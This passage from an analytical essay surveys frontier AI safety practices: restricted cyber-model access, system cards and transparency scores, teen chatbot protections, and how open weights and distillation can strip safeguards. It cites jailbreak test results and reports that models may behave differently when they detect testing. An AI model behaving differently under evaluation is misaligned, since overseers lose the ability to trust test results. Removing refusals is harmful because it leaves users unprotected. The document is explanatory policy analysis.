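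Restricted access has so far survived intense competition. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Cyber in the week that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's best model on a widely used index of AI performance. The arrangement may last because the customers who would complain most, such as a bank's security team, can get the permissive model, and most other people never ask for help with hacking.

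Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are harder to classify. A lab has nothing to restrict until its model is good enough at hacking, so the lack of an access programme isn't evidence that the lab dropped the protection.

### System cards

A system card lets outsiders see what the lab tested and object if the lab ignored a danger, though it doesn't stop anyone from misusing the model. Most large labs publish something similar, but they differ in when they publish it and what they leave out.

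| Lab | A model from 2025 and its card | Outcome | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, published on launch day | Carried | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, published about three weeks after the first public version | Added later | −6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, no card | Dropped for this model | −14 |
| Meta | Llama 4, a short card published on launch day | Carried | −29 |
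| xAI | Grok 4, published about six weeks after launch | Added later | Not scored in 2024 |

One model isn't enough to judge a lab's whole record. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 on launch day, but said GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. That exemption is risky because the lab decides which of its models count as frontier.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI scored 14. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, said xAI shared nothing about its training data, its models' risks or how it reduced them. The index assessed xAI's previous model, Grok 3, so the later model card for Grok 4 doesn't contradict this.

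Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions for 2025 and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. In 2024, every company had prepared its own report, and much of that year's improvement came from information in those reports. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted their own reports, but the researchers had to compile the ones on Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. But changes in the questions can't explain why some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

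Labs tend to describe their safety tests in too little detail for anyone to repeat them. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much of its training data overlapped with its tests, so a model could score well partly by remembering the answers. Anthropic did better than most labs, but *Behold Mythos!*, an account of the Fable 5 launch, lists the model's size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

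The tests have also become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested. A lab could then publish a full and honest card that misses a dangerous ability.

The index offers some evidence about rivalry. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, public comparison would lead to a race to the middle, in which the worst performers improve but the rest have no added reason to.

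Customers may have more influence than rivals on how much AI companies disclose. The most open companies sell mainly to other businesses, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that they score about five times as high as the others for disclosing the data, labour and computing power behind their models. Unlike someone using a chatbot on a phone, a bank buying an AI system can refuse to sign until its lawyers have seen the paperwork. But this group has only four companies, and IBM alone accounts for much of the difference.

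### Teenagers and chatbots

Lawsuits and new laws seem to have done more than competition to bring in protections for teenagers who use chatbots. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. The same month, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

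| Company | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Introduced parental controls in September 2025 and age estimation in January 2026 | Added later |
| Meta | Restricted teenagers' conversations about romance and self-harm in August 2025, and suspended their access to AI characters in January 2026 | Added later |
| Google | Added extra limits when it opened its chatbot to teenagers in 2023 | Carried |
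| xAI | Offered a Kids Mode, which reviewers at Common Sense Media found ineffective in January 2026 | Nominal |
| Anthropic | Admitted only adults to its chatbot | A different protection |

OpenAI launched its parental controls 34 days after the Raine family sued. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours or switch off features such as voice, and OpenAI can alert the parent if it detects signs of serious distress. As with Instagram's parental tools, the controls don't work until someone links the accounts, and a teenager can avoid them by opening another account.

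Age estimation depends less on parents. OpenAI's software estimates whether a person is under 18 from their behaviour, such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use it. If the estimate is uncertain, the software applies the teenage settings, which an adult can remove by proving their age. The system will inconvenience some adults and miss some children, but it changes the default settings, the approach that worked best in the audits of social media.

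Regulators and lawmakers were applying pressure at the same time. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The next month California passed a law that took effect in January 2026. It requires covered companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and take steps to stop chatbots from producing sexual material for them. The law also allows injured users to sue.

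Copying could still have shaped the details. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its own characters two months later, which was enough time to follow Character.AI's example. But both companies were defending lawsuits about harm to young people, and Meta had been promising new parental controls since October. I think legal pressure explains most of the change.

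xAI faced the same law and the same federal inquiry as its rivals, yet apparently ended up with the weakest protection. It had introduced flirtatious animated companions in July 2025, which suggests that it saw a commercial advantage in offering what other labs restricted.

### Why a copied model can lose its safeguards

Most of these protections work because people reach the model through the company's own servers, where the company can run a filter, check a user's identity, estimate their age or close their account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model elsewhere without those protections.

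Copying a model's parameters also copies its trained refusals, because they are part of the parameters. But people who have the parameters can change them to remove the refusals and other safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe the methods for preventing this as immature.

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without having its parameters, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Suppose a company asks a leading model 100,000 programming questions and trains its own model on the replies. The new model learns to program, but it doesn't learn to refuse requests about weapons, because none of the questions were about weapons. If a few replies are refusals, the company will probably throw them out, since they contain no programming.

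The filter is even less likely to be copied, because it is a separate program and the copier sees only that some requests fail, not how the filter works. Distillation makes a model's abilities cheaper to copy, but to reproduce the original's protections, the copier would still have to do its own safety training, build its own filter and pay people to maintain both, at about the same cost as before.

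In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through thousands of fake accounts, and warned that the resulting models might lack Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in making these claims, because these companies undercut its prices.

Independent comparisons found weak refusals in some open-weight models. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models from DeepSeek against American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI and these models are now old.

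An earlier comparison suggests that openness only partly explains weak refusals. In January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated attack to try 50 harmful requests on several models. DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of them. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 failed to block 96%, while two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, failed to block 86% and 26%. A closed model can have poor refusals if its maker doesn't work on them. But unlike with an open model, the maker can later improve it or put a filter in front of it for every user.

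A lab can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This protection may hold up better than the others once people can download the model. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that it resists tampering better than trained refusals do. It probably suits biology better than hacking, because a lab can leave out some virology without ruining its product, but a model that can't write good code is hard to sell. Labs also struggle to find every dangerous passage in such large datasets.

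### How long a restriction lasts

Open-weight models are close behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average gap at around four months in September, and Bengio and colleagues had put it at under a year in November 2025.

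General scores may be a poor guide to dangerous abilities. The research group Epoch AI estimated the gap for hacking at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If that average applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April, a comparable open-weight model would have arrived in October or November. Some advances can take longer than average to match. Still, restricting a model seems to give defenders some months to repair their software rather than keep the ability from attackers permanently.

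Open-weight models also strengthen the marginal-risk argument behind the competitor clauses, though the argument applies to some users more than others. A skilled criminal group can run a large model on its own hardware, but an impulsive teenager probably won't, so a filter on a popular chatbot is useful even when an unfiltered model exists.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open models care about who controls the technology. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa can use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves, even without a signal. Mozilla makes open software and is not neutral, but companies that sell access to large models had little reason to build either of these tools.

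A downloaded model can't be taken away. Customers who relied on Anthropic's earlier Fable and Mythos models lost access when the government intervened, while someone with a copy of an open model could have kept working. This is also the main objection to open release, because if researchers discover a month after launch that a model is dangerous, the company can remove it from its own servers but can't recall the downloaded copies.

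Openness can also help protections spread. Outside researchers can examine an open model closely, test its safeguards and publish better ones. Bengio and colleagues report that makers of closed models often adopt safety practices developed on open ones. A small company can use a published safeguard instead of inventing its own, much as small platforms could use PhotoDNA. But models described as open usually aren't fully open. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none disclosed its training data fully enough to meet the standard definition of open-source AI, so outsiders often can't check whether a lab removed dangerous material.

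The two sides are partly talking about different models. The cassava app runs on a phone and couldn't help anyone attack a power station, while the worst dangers come from the largest models, which few people can run at home. A government could leave small models alone and ask for more evidence before a lab released the parameters of a very capable one. Supporters of openness would reply that this lets a few companies control the most powerful systems, and that today's large models may run on phones in a few years.
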